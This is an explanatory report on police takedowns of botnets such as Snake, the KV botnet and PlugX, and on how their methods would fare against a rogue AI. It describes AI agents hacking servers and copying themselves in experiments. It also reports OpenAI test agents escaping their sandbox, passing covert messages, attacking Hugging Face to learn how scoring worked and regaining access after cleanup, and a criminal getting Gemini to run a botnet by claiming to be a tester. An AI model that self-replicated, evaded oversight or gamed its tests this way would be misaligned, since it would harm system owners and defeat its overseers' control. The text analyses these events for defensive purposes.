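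The US government had been investigating Snake and related tools for nearly 20 years by the time the FBI applied for its warrant. Turla kept revising Snake during that time, including after security companies had described it publicly.

### PERSEUS and eight computers

The FBI's tool, PERSEUS, began as a test for Snake. It sent a computer what looked like an ordinary request for a web page, along with the computer's secret code. A clean computer returned the page, while an infected one gave a reply that only Snake would give. Between March 3 and May 3, 2023, the FBI used it to confirm infections on eight US computers in Oregon, South Carolina, Georgia, Connecticut and California. They used 19 IP addresses in total because two of them connected through several.

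PERSEUS could also pose as Turla's operators. It completed Snake's whole procedure for opening a session, then sent built-in commands that made the program stop and overwrite vital parts of itself. Shutting down the running copy was enough for Qakbot, but Snake was built to stay on a computer indefinitely, so the FBI had to destroy the installed copy too.

Forry told the judge that the FBI had tested the commands extensively and that the computers worked normally afterwards. A clean computer could not have processed the commands, and the warrant covered only the eight machines that had already tested positive.

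The judge signed the warrant on May 4, and the FBI planned to act around May 8, at the same time as several foreign governments. If the partners had cleaned the computers one by one, Turla could have used the remaining infections to watch the method and then changed Snake. The FBI said it was working remotely because the computers had to be cleaned simultaneously and it didn't have enough people with the right training to visit even these few sites at once.

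The eight were a small fraction of the hundreds of infections worldwide. The Justice Department did not announce how many computers the foreign partners had cleaned, but said the FBI was giving authorities in other countries information about infections and how to deal with them. On the day of the announcement, intelligence and security agencies from five countries published technical details that network staff could use to look for Snake.

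The operation did not fix the weaknesses Turla had used to get in, or remove any other malware. Turla often installed a keylogger, which records everything typed on a computer, so it probably had passwords for many of the machines and could use them to log in and reinstall Snake. The FBI had already seen Snake survive some owners' attempts to remove it.

### A botnet that lived in routers' memory

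Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, used the KV botnet to hide its location, much as 911 S5's customers had used hijacked PCs. Its intrusions into water and energy companies seemed to come from routers in nearby homes or small offices.

Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models that their manufacturers no longer supported, so known weaknesses would never be fixed. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (2023), restarting a router was enough to remove the KV malware. But many routers run for long periods without a restart, and owners who didn't know about the infection had no reason to restart theirs. The hackers could also infect a router again after a restart.

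The FBI used the botnet's own commands to find the infected routers. It requested each router's address and the addresses of the machines that controlled it, and only an infected router could respond. The FBI then sent a command that deleted the malware.

The hackers could have reinfected the routers after the FBI deleted the malware, so the FBI sent further commands to keep them out. These blocked incoming traffic of the kind that only the botnet used, and outgoing traffic to the machines that controlled it. The FBI could also make any remaining malware communicate only with itself. It shut down a VPN program through which the hackers connected directly to some routers. The government redacted parts of the public affidavit, including one of the measures against reinfection.

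The FBI's protections also disappeared when the router restarted. The FBI told the judge that it was choosing limited steps that owners could reverse, and that it would not install any software. This lowered the risk of breaking someone's router, and the FBI had tested the delete command on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found in the botnet. But an owner who followed the standard advice to restart routers regularly would be left with a clean device that still had its old weakness.

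The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (2024) urged owners to replace such routers. The FBI asked internet providers to pass the message on to customers it could not contact directly.

### The attempt to rebuild the KV botnet

The operators reacted within days of the first warrant, which a judge signed on December 6, 2023. They spent eight hours on December 8 trying to break into routers and other devices, about ten more hours on December 9, and another hour on December 11, according to Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* (2024). Black Lotus Labs is the research team of Lumen, a US company that could see these connections because it carries a large amount of internet traffic.

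In those few days the hackers' server contacted 3,045 devices. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all the ProSAFEs then connected to the internet. The hackers had previously taken over an average of just over 100 devices a month.

Black Lotus Labs found that 630 of the devices, about 21%, communicated with the hackers' server on more than one day in December, and called this the reinfection rate. Some of these devices may have lost the malware and been infected again. But not every contact was a successful infection, and the operators could also have been checking on routers they still controlled or repeating failed attempts.

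Black Lotus Labs attributes the surge to the FBI's operation, and the dates fit. But on December 5, the day before the judge signed the first warrant, the hackers started using a backup server and targeted about 171 ProSAFE devices. They may have been expanding the botnet anyway, or may have had another reason to expect trouble.

Lumen also tried to keep the hackers from rebuilding the botnet. On December 12 it began discarding all traffic on its network to the botnet's known servers, and in January it did the same for the backup servers. Black Lotus Labs found no new control servers that month and concluded that the main part of the botnet, the KV cluster, was no longer working. The FBI was cleaning the routers while Lumen cut off the servers, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

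A second part of the network, called JDY, which the hackers used to scan the internet for possible targets, recovered. It shrank from about 1,500 devices in December 2023 to about 650 in mid-January 2024, probably because the operators were busy trying to save the KV cluster. By 2026 it had more than 1,500 devices again, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. It once contained only two Cisco router models, but now included devices from several other manufacturers, such as Ubiquiti, Linksys and the camera maker Hikvision. Most of the devices were in the United States.

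Reports that the KV botnet itself had come back are less convincing. In November 2024, the security company SecurityScorecard warned that Volt Typhoon had returned and had compromised 30% of visible Cisco RV320 and RV325 routers in 37 days, as reported in Security Affairs' *China’s Volt Typhoon botnet has re-emerged*. But SecurityScorecard had published the same figures that January in *Volt Typhoon* (2024), which said the routers "may have been" compromised. The figures cover December 1, 2023 to January 7, 2024, the weeks around the takedown, so they can't show a return ten months later. In 2026, Black Lotus Labs still described the KV cluster as largely defunct.

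### PlugX and the seven-dollar address

PlugX is a remote access program that Chinese hacking groups have used for more than 15 years. According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid one group, Mustang Panda, to develop its own version. Some variants could copy themselves onto any USB stick plugged into an infected computer. The stick then carried the malware to other computers, including ones kept off the internet for security, and could carry stolen files back out.

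*A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, by Szappanos for the security company Sophos, describes a variant that spread on USB sticks and first drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022. In January 2023 it appeared in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, and there were also infections in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

All the samples Sophos described contacted a single IP address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address, as two of its researchers explained in *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024). The takeover cost $7, according to the news site The Record. Sekoia set up a simple web server there as a sinkhole and expected a few thousand computers to contact it, but it received requests from 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses every day.

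Over six months the total passed 2.5 million addresses but, as with Torpig, the count over a shorter period is the better guide to the number of infected machines. When the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, press accounts, including one by Security Affairs, reported millions of victims worldwide, a figure that may well come from the 2.5 million addresses.

Mustang Panda could no longer reach these computers through the old address, and Aimé and Meslay called the botnet "dead" in that sense. But the malware on them would still accept commands from whoever held the address, or from anyone who could intercept the traffic to it. Another criminal could have bought the address for $7 and taken control of tens of thousands of computers.

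### The self-delete command

PlugX had a command for deleting itself, and Sekoia worked out how to send it. The company also proposed having the server send a program that would remove PlugX from both the computer and any USB stick plugged into it (SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*). This would have been more thorough but also more intrusive, because defenders would have run new code on strangers' computers and deleted files from their USB sticks.

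Sekoia could technically have sent the command itself, but it left the decision to national authorities. French judicial authorities began a clean-up in July 2024, when thousands of machines in France were infected. Partner countries received the method through Europol, and the campaign used an online portal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*.

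The FBI tested the commands with its French partners before using them in the United States. It found that they removed PlugX, did not interfere with the computer's normal functions and did not collect the content of people's files. The Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. Nine consecutive fourteen-day warrants would cover August 30 to January 3, so the FBI could probably send the commands throughout that period. This gave computers that were rarely switched on several months to connect and receive them.

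The FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Because that figure combines computers and networks, the number of individual machines is unclear, and the Justice Department did not say how many infections there were before the operation. The figure is much smaller than the 90,000 or more addresses Sekoia counted each day, but most of those were probably in other countries.

Owners learned about the deletion only afterwards, through their internet providers. The FBI did not tell them beforehand because it feared that the hackers would make changes, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. That risk seems lower than it was with Snake, since Mustang Panda had lost control of the address these computers contacted, but the FBI could not rule out that the group had another way to reach some of them.

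### Sticks in drawers and computers offline

The self-delete command removed PlugX from the computer but not from USB sticks. An infected stick could go unused for years and then infect the next computer someone plugged it into, including one the FBI had cleaned. Vumetric's *French Authorities Launch Operation to Remove PlugX Malware from Infected Systems* (2024) reports Sekoia's warning about this risk.

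Sekoia's second method would have removed the malware from these sticks only if they were plugged into an infected computer that was online when the program arrived.

Neither method could clean computers that never connect to the internet, because they couldn't contact the sinkhole to receive a command. The USB variant, unlike ordinary malware, could infect these computers. Someone would have to find and clean them by hand. A USB stick taken from one of them to an office PC could start the infection there again.

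If PlugX reinfected a cleaned computer, the computer would contact the same address again, and whoever ran the sinkhole could see the reinfection. They could also delete the malware again if they still had legal permission, which in the United States ended when the last warrant expired.

### When infections come back

In all three cases the FBI removed the malware but left open the route the hackers had first used to get in. Changing passwords or replacing a router was up to the owner.

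Hackers who keep looking for weak devices can also build a new network from other machines, as JDY's operators did. In January 2024 the FBI neutralised a network of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had been using (Justice Department). It later acted against another router network, which a GRU unit used to redirect victims' internet traffic (Justice Department).

Operators may also resist during a clean-up. In 2024, in another operation against a Chinese state botnet, someone flooded the FBI's servers with traffic to stop the bureau from sending commands. The attack failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

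PlugX had no such defender. It kept spreading after Mustang Panda lost the address, as Conficker did after its authors went quiet. The KV botnet's malware, by contrast, vanished whenever a router restarted, so its operators had to break in again to keep their network going.

PlugX was easier to remove from the computers that contacted its server because it had no operator. Nobody was changing the malware or competing for the server, so the FBI could spend four months deleting it one computer at a time. A slow clean-up of Snake would have given Turla time to respond.

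## What AI systems have done on machines that are not theirs

People wrote and controlled the malware in Snake, PlugX and the other botnets. In 2026, researchers and companies described AI systems that broke into other computers by working out the steps themselves, and in some experiments the AI also copied a model onto the computer it had hacked. These systems were agents, built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an agent, a program runs the model's output as commands on a computer and returns the results to the model, so it can work through a long task. Anyone trying to remove such a system would first need to know where its model was running.

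### Copying a model onto a hacked server

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an agent could hack a server and set up a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In most of them, the agent ran in one isolated environment, and a second on the same server stood in for a separate machine hosting a website with a planted weakness.

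The agent had to find the weakness, use it to get a login for the target machine, and then copy over the model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model), the software for running them, and the agent program. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

The researchers used four kinds of weakness, all common on real websites. One site had a login check that an attacker could get around. Another ran visitors' input as code, and a third passed it to the database as a command. The fourth did not properly check who was asking for a page. Each site had only one weakness, which was fairly easy to exploit, and no other defences.

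The agent was instructed to hack the target and make the copy, so the experiment measured what the models can do, not whether they would do it unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests.

| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
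| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
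| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their models on their own servers, so the researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy instead. Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at installing another developer's model. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

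The headline percentages from Air and colleagues exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those runs lowers its rate from 19% to 7%. The higher figure is more relevant to a rogue AI, because a system copying itself on its own initiative would not refuse.

Breaking in was usually easier than getting a copy to run. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Claude Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs and started the software for running them in 26, but only six of those copies responded. Most of the rise in the success rate to 81% three months later came from the last steps, which are ordinary software installation. AI companies train their models to do that kind of work for customers, so the rates will probably keep rising.

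### From one copy to the next

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and had them attack new websites with different weaknesses. Excluding refusals, a copy succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. Multiplying the three rates gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all three steps without a retry. A persistent agent could retry failed steps, which would improve its chances considerably.

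The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across a chain of four machines, which the researchers had rented from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to an agent on the first machine. The agent hacked the second machine, installed itself there and passed on the instruction. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. After 2 hours and 41 minutes there were three new copies, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

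The researchers helped the agents considerably by telling each one where its target was and giving every target a processor powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that are also easy to hack. They also note that real websites rarely store a login for the underlying server where a visitor could reach it, and that many have firewalls and monitoring that the test sites lacked.

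Monitoring could detect the copying itself, because Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 GB and a server that has just received it starts using its processors heavily. But large transfers and heavy processor use are normal at a company that develops AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to notice an intrusion, a figure from the security company Mandiant.

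### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model's weights depends on how many numbers, or parameters, it has and how many bits each takes. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each its weights take 122 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 244 billion bytes, or 244 GB. Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. At 8 bits the weights take 122 GB, close to the 119 GB that the agents copied, and at 4 bits they take 61 GB.

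To work at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the memory of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two data-centre processors with 80 GB each. Together these can hold the model's 119 GB of weights and the text it is working on.

An ordinary office PC has no separate graphics card, and gaming cards commonly have 8 to 16 GB of memory. Even Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer card, has 32 GB, about half of what Qwen3.5-122B needs at 4 bits. A computer can also run a model from its main memory, but usually much more slowly.

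Qwen3.6-27B is a more realistic size for home computers. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at 16 bits each and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version would just fit on a 16 GB graphics card. Air and colleagues ran the model on a single A100, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, so their 33% result may not hold for the 4-bit version.

These sizes allow a rough estimate of how many computers in a botnet like Emotet could run a capable model. About 50,000 computers contacted the police servers after the Emotet takeover. How many had a large enough graphics card is unknown, but probably few did, since Emotet infected many companies and public bodies. If 1% did, that would be 500 computers. Fewer would be available at once, because owners switch their computers off. In the Torpig botnet, about 27% of the infected machines were online at a typical moment, which would leave around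 135 of the 500.

The 1% is only an assumption, and each additional percentage point would add 500 computers. One percent of the 1.6 million addresses that police linked to Emotet would be 16,000, but that list overstated the number of infected machines. For Qwen3.5-122B, the number would be close to zero using either total, because hardly any home or office computers have enough graphics memory.

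Home internet connections would also slow the copying. Uploading 119 GB at 20 megabits per second takes about 13 hours, and 13.5 GB takes an hour and a half. An AI that needed full copies of itself would do better to look for servers in data centres.

### A worm that borrows processors

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, built and tested a worm that used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it found (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026, a preprint under peer review). Conficker, by contrast, came with its methods built in. In the new worm's design, most infected machines do not need to hold the model.

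The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. It ran without human help in 15 trials of seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a copy of its agent on 20.4, about 62% of the network. In some trials it produced seven generations of copies.

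These figures come from an easy network. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus or other active defences, and every machine could reach every other. A company's network would mix a few vulnerable computers with many that are properly protected. The researchers say they measured how well the worm could reason about weaknesses, not whether it could find rare targets or stay hidden. They left out features that would have helped it hide.

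Only 44% of attacks gained administrator control, and most of the others failed because the model wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this because several copies could attack the same machine in different ways. Once it had control of a machine, it started a working copy of its agent there in 88% of cases. The researchers had built tools for this step because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself.

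The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. When given published descriptions of the flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three additional machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. Patching one flaw would therefore not stop such a worm, although it would stop one that relied only on that flaw.

Five of the 33 machines represented computers with powerful graphics processors. The worm is designed so that a copy on one of these runs the model, and copies on the other 28 send their queries to it. In the main runs, however, the researchers did not have enough hardware to equip every simulated network, so all queries went to a pool of graphics processors that they provided. The average of 20.4 machines is therefore not a count of machines running the model. In a separate test, the worm installed a working model and agent on a machine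 with its own graphics processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network because it made hundreds of requests to the model for each target. Guan and colleagues note that this gives defenders more time to react than a conventional worm would, but they expect that time to shrink as models and processors improve.

Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt failed. The researchers therefore checked each machine directly instead of relying on the worm's own records, and they built the barriers around the network into a part of the system that the agent could not reach.

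### Three ways to run an AI on hijacked computers

The simplest arrangement is to run a full copy of the model on each hijacked machine, as in Palisade's experiment. Each copy can work independently, so defenders would have to find them all. But the AI can use only machines with enough graphics memory, which rules out most machines in a typical botnet.

An AI could also split one model over many weaker computers, each holding part of the weights. With its weights stored at 4 bits each, Qwen3.5-122B would need at least eight computers with 8 GB of graphics memory, or about ten to leave room for other data. Palisade's researchers split this model over two processors, but both were in the same server, with a fast connection between them. None of the experiments or attacks described here involved a model split across hijacked home computers.

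A model split across several computers would run much more slowly over the internet. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token must pass through every part of the model in order. With ten computers and a delay of 30 milliseconds between one and the next, each token would take at least 0.3 seconds, so a 1,000-token answer would take at least five minutes. An agent can need hundreds of answers to attack one machine. The model would also stop if one owner switched off their PC, until another computer took over that part.

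In the third arrangement, the hijacked computers run only a light program that contacts a model hosted elsewhere. Almost any computer can do this, including a router or a cheap office PC, but the program is of little use once someone shuts down the model or blocks the connection. Guan and colleagues' worm combines this arrangement with full copies of the model, which run on some victims' machines and serve the weaker ones. They argue that no one could stop it at a single point. In the two real incidents below, the model stayed on a company's servers.

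### An AI assistant moves a botnet

In spring 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini model to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He also had access to the clinic's database. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on about 200 logs of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer. The logs cover March 19 to April 21.

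Firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block the method his bots used to connect to their command server, so he decided to set up a new server. He had the AI summarise how the old system worked and then told it in one sentence to study the move. It started work at 12:42 UTC, and by 12:48 it had the new server running and had fixed the errors that came up.

But when the criminal came back from a break at 14:20, the AI reported that no bots had connected to the new server. At 15:12 it worked out that the old and new servers were sharing the bots' connections, and told him to switch off the old one. At 15:22 it confirmed that all the bots were back. The move took two hours and 40 minutes, including the break, rather than the six minutes in TrendAI's title.

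TrendAI concludes that takedowns lose some of their impact when criminals can rebuild so quickly. The logs partly support this, since the criminal had the instructions for a new server in a few short text files and the AI did nearly all the technical work. But his old server was still running, so he was not recovering from a takedown. The bots' connections could reach either server, which suggests that he still controlled the address they used. In the Qakbot operation, the police took the relays away from the administrators and changed the encryption keys, so a new server would not have restored contact with those bots, however quickly an AI had set it up.

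The model was also not running on the clinic's computers, which ran a short script that checked the command server for orders every five seconds. The criminal sent his requests to Google's model, which gave Google some control over what he could do. The model refused when he asked for a program that would spread by itself to as many machines as possible, but it had helped with much of the rest after he told it he was an authorised security tester.

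### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The AI in the clinic case did what a criminal asked, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

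Some tasks may have been impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents had found that they could leave messages for each other in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. On July 8, they used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet.

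METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to OpenAI to study what had happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. Many of the agents already had the answers to their tasks, but they mistakenly believed the test would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

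On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the message board. The next day agents used the logins and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run commands on its servers. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

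### Commands from a public dataset

The agents controlled the hijacked servers much as botnet operators control bots. One agent used a public dataset on Hugging Face, the victim's own platform, as a command server. It wrote a small program that checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands, carried them out and uploaded the results.

The agents also hid behind another organisation's machine, as 911 S5's customers had done. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and sent some of their traffic through it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes the first stage of the attack as reaching a launchpad through other parties' infrastructure. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

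Hugging Face could see from these actions that an AI system was attacking it, but not whose. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether that model ran on a company's servers or was one that anyone could download.

The model was running on computers that OpenAI controlled. Its commands ran first in OpenAI's sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and reached the outside machines from there. Hugging Face's servers ran the small program that fetched commands, so this was the third arrangement, with a remote model and light programs on the victims' machines. The attack could therefore be stopped at Hugging Face, by removing the programs and the agents' access, or at OpenAI, by switching off the model.

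### How the attack ended

Hugging Face responded to the attack without knowing who was behind it. It fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen logins. Its staff first tried to analyze what the agents had done with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days they said it would normally take.

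The attack was already weakening. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12, including a large part of two separate batches that stopped at the same time. METR did not know why, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to Hugging Face's defences.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call team let the test continue. On July 5, after the agents overloaded the service, OpenAI took it offline and later rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and a day later agents had found a new way to leave messages. As with Emotet and TrickBot, the defenders had removed one communication channel but not the systems that could switch to another.

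The agents turned to OpenAI's own network between July 13 and July 19. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found a stolen key and other material that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.

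Early on July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected servers. By July 23, OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and had locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model. On July 29, ten days after the response began, it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

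## What each takedown relied on, and whether a rogue AI would provide it

Whether botnet methods would work on a rogue AI depends partly on whether the hijacked computers hold full copies of its model, parts of a split model, or only light programs that contact a model elsewhere. The table compares eight botnet takedowns on six conditions that helped the defenders. "Yes" under "No reaction" means accounts of the operation describe no resistance during it.

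| Case | Machines could be found | Servers or domains to seize | Keys held, or unsigned orders accepted | Shutdown or update command | No reaction | Operators or money within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2009) | Yes | Domain names only | No | Signed updates only | No | No |
| GameOver Zeus (2014) | Yes | Partly | No | Signed updates only | Yes, for six weeks | No |
| Emotet (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
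| Snake (2023) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qakbot (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money only |
| KV botnet (2023–24) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 911 S5 (2024) | Partly | Yes | Probably, but unused | Yes, but unused | Yes | Yes |
| PlugX (2024–25) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In five of these cases (Emotet, Snake, Qakbot, the KV botnet and PlugX), defenders could remove the malware over the internet because they could send it a command it would accept. They couldn't do this with Conficker and GameOver Zeus, so they cut the bots off from their operators and left owners to clean their own computers. The table covers only eight cases, and it probably makes takedowns look easier than they are because police announce successes more readily than failures.

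### Finding the machines

Police found most bots because the bots kept contacting servers that the police controlled. A rogue AI would be just as exposed if it put only a small program on each hijacked computer and ran the model elsewhere. The program would have to regularly contact the model, or whatever relays the model's orders, and anyone who took over the address it contacts could collect the victims' IP addresses.

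A full copy of a rogue AI doesn't have to contact anyone. Air and colleagues describe the copies in Palisade Research's experiments as having no external dependencies once the transfer is complete. A sinkhole would record nothing from such a copy. Snake is the closest match among the eight cases, because it had no central server and each infected computer typically knew the addresses of only four others. The FBI spent years tracing its connections from one victim to the next.

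A full copy does leave other traces. Another copy made it, so the records on one machine may show which machine attacked it and which ones it attacked next. It also uses a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at 575 watts. Running all day at full power, the card would add about $70 a month to the owner's bill at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the computer would be hot, noisy and slow. Conficker's victims had no such warning. In a data centre, one more busy processor looks normal, but the hosting company knows which customer is using it.

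Security software could also search for the weights, much as owners used a search pattern published by the BKA to find Emotet's file. With an open-weight model, this would produce many false alarms, because plenty of people keep the same files for legitimate reasons.

Defenders would also have fewer places to look than they did with a botnet, because few home and office computers have enough graphics memory to run the AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. This concentration helps most against an AI that needs a lot of computing power. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train may run on only a few, and Barnett warns that governments may have no records they could use to trace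 smuggled chips.

When a model is split across several computers, they have to exchange data for every token, so an investigator who examines one could find the addresses of its neighbours and trace the rest from there. Researchers map peer-to-peer botnets similarly. Barnett suggests that internet providers could watch for the traffic patterns of a model being trained across many sites, though he thinks a competent opponent might evade this. Running a model involves less traffic than training one, so it would probably be harder to detect.

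### Servers, domains and the company that hosts the model

The 911 S5 operation worked because the infected computers were useless to customers without the service's servers. Light programs depend on the model in the same way. A company that hosts the model can close the account or stop the model without having to find the infected computers. Google could do this to the criminal who ran his botnet with Gemini, and OpenAI eventually did it to its own agents.

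Even the host may need time to shut down a rogue AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single button can shut off AI, because the strongest systems run across many computers. Companies are building layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need. After its first warning about the agents' message board, OpenAI took more than three weeks to connect the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

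A rogue AI might also host its own model. If it rented servers, police could get a court order against the hosting company, as they did for the servers 911 S5 leased in the United States. If it used hijacked servers, it would be like the worm built at the University of Toronto. Guan and colleagues argue that a provider's refusals and usage limits don't affect such a worm, since it doesn't use a commercial AI service.

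But that worm depended by design on the few machines that could run its model, five of the 33 in the test network. If defenders disconnected all five, the programs on the other machines could no longer plan an attack. Any one of the five left running could keep spreading the worm. The main runs did not test this dependence.

Full copies offer almost nothing to seize, with the partial exception of the source of their weights. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the first machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, after working out for itself that the model was publicly available there. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6. Such a download leaves a record with the site, which could refuse it, but that would not stop copies already running.

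### Giving the AI an order it will accept

A light program is ordinary code with a fixed set of commands. Defenders who control the place where it looks for orders can send it those commands, unless it checks orders for a signature, as Conficker did. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent issued its orders through a dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, so the company could in principle have replaced them, as police replaced Emotet's update. It rebuilt the servers instead, which is more work but also removes anything else the agents may have left there.

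A full copy has no equivalent of Qakbot's shutdown command or PlugX's self-delete command. The software that runs the model will stop if someone with control of the computer tells it to, but it isn't designed to take that command from a stranger on the internet. As the nearest substitute, defenders could try to plant a message that tells the agent to stop or to reveal where it is running, since language models sometimes follow instructions in material they read. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a self-copying message spread through AI applications this way.

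Sending the agent a message would be much less reliable than the commands the FBI used. The FBI could test the KV botnet's delete command on each router model beforehand and expect the same result on every router of that model. A language model may respond differently to the same message each time. Defenders also wouldn't know how the agent's existing instructions required it to handle messages from outsiders.

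Without a removal command, someone with control of the machine has to remove the software. A cloud company can shut down a rented server within minutes. Removal from a home computer depends on the owner, and in a typical country Conficker infections fell by only 37% a year. Authorities can also clean hacked websites without waiting for each owner, as they did with 14,971 sites in Operation Endgame in June 2026.

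Of the three arrangements, a split model is probably the easiest to stop. Disconnecting one computer would halt the whole model until another took over its part, so the AI would have to keep spare computers ready. In principle, defenders could also join the network, as CrowdStrike joined Sality's. Their machine could then return wrong numbers, which would spoil every answer the model produced.

### How quickly an AI could respond

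Conficker's creators took about three weeks to respond to the Working Group, and the KV botnet's operators were trying to break into more devices within two days of the first warrant. An AI might need only hours, judging by how quickly Gemini set up a replacement command server for the criminal who was using it.

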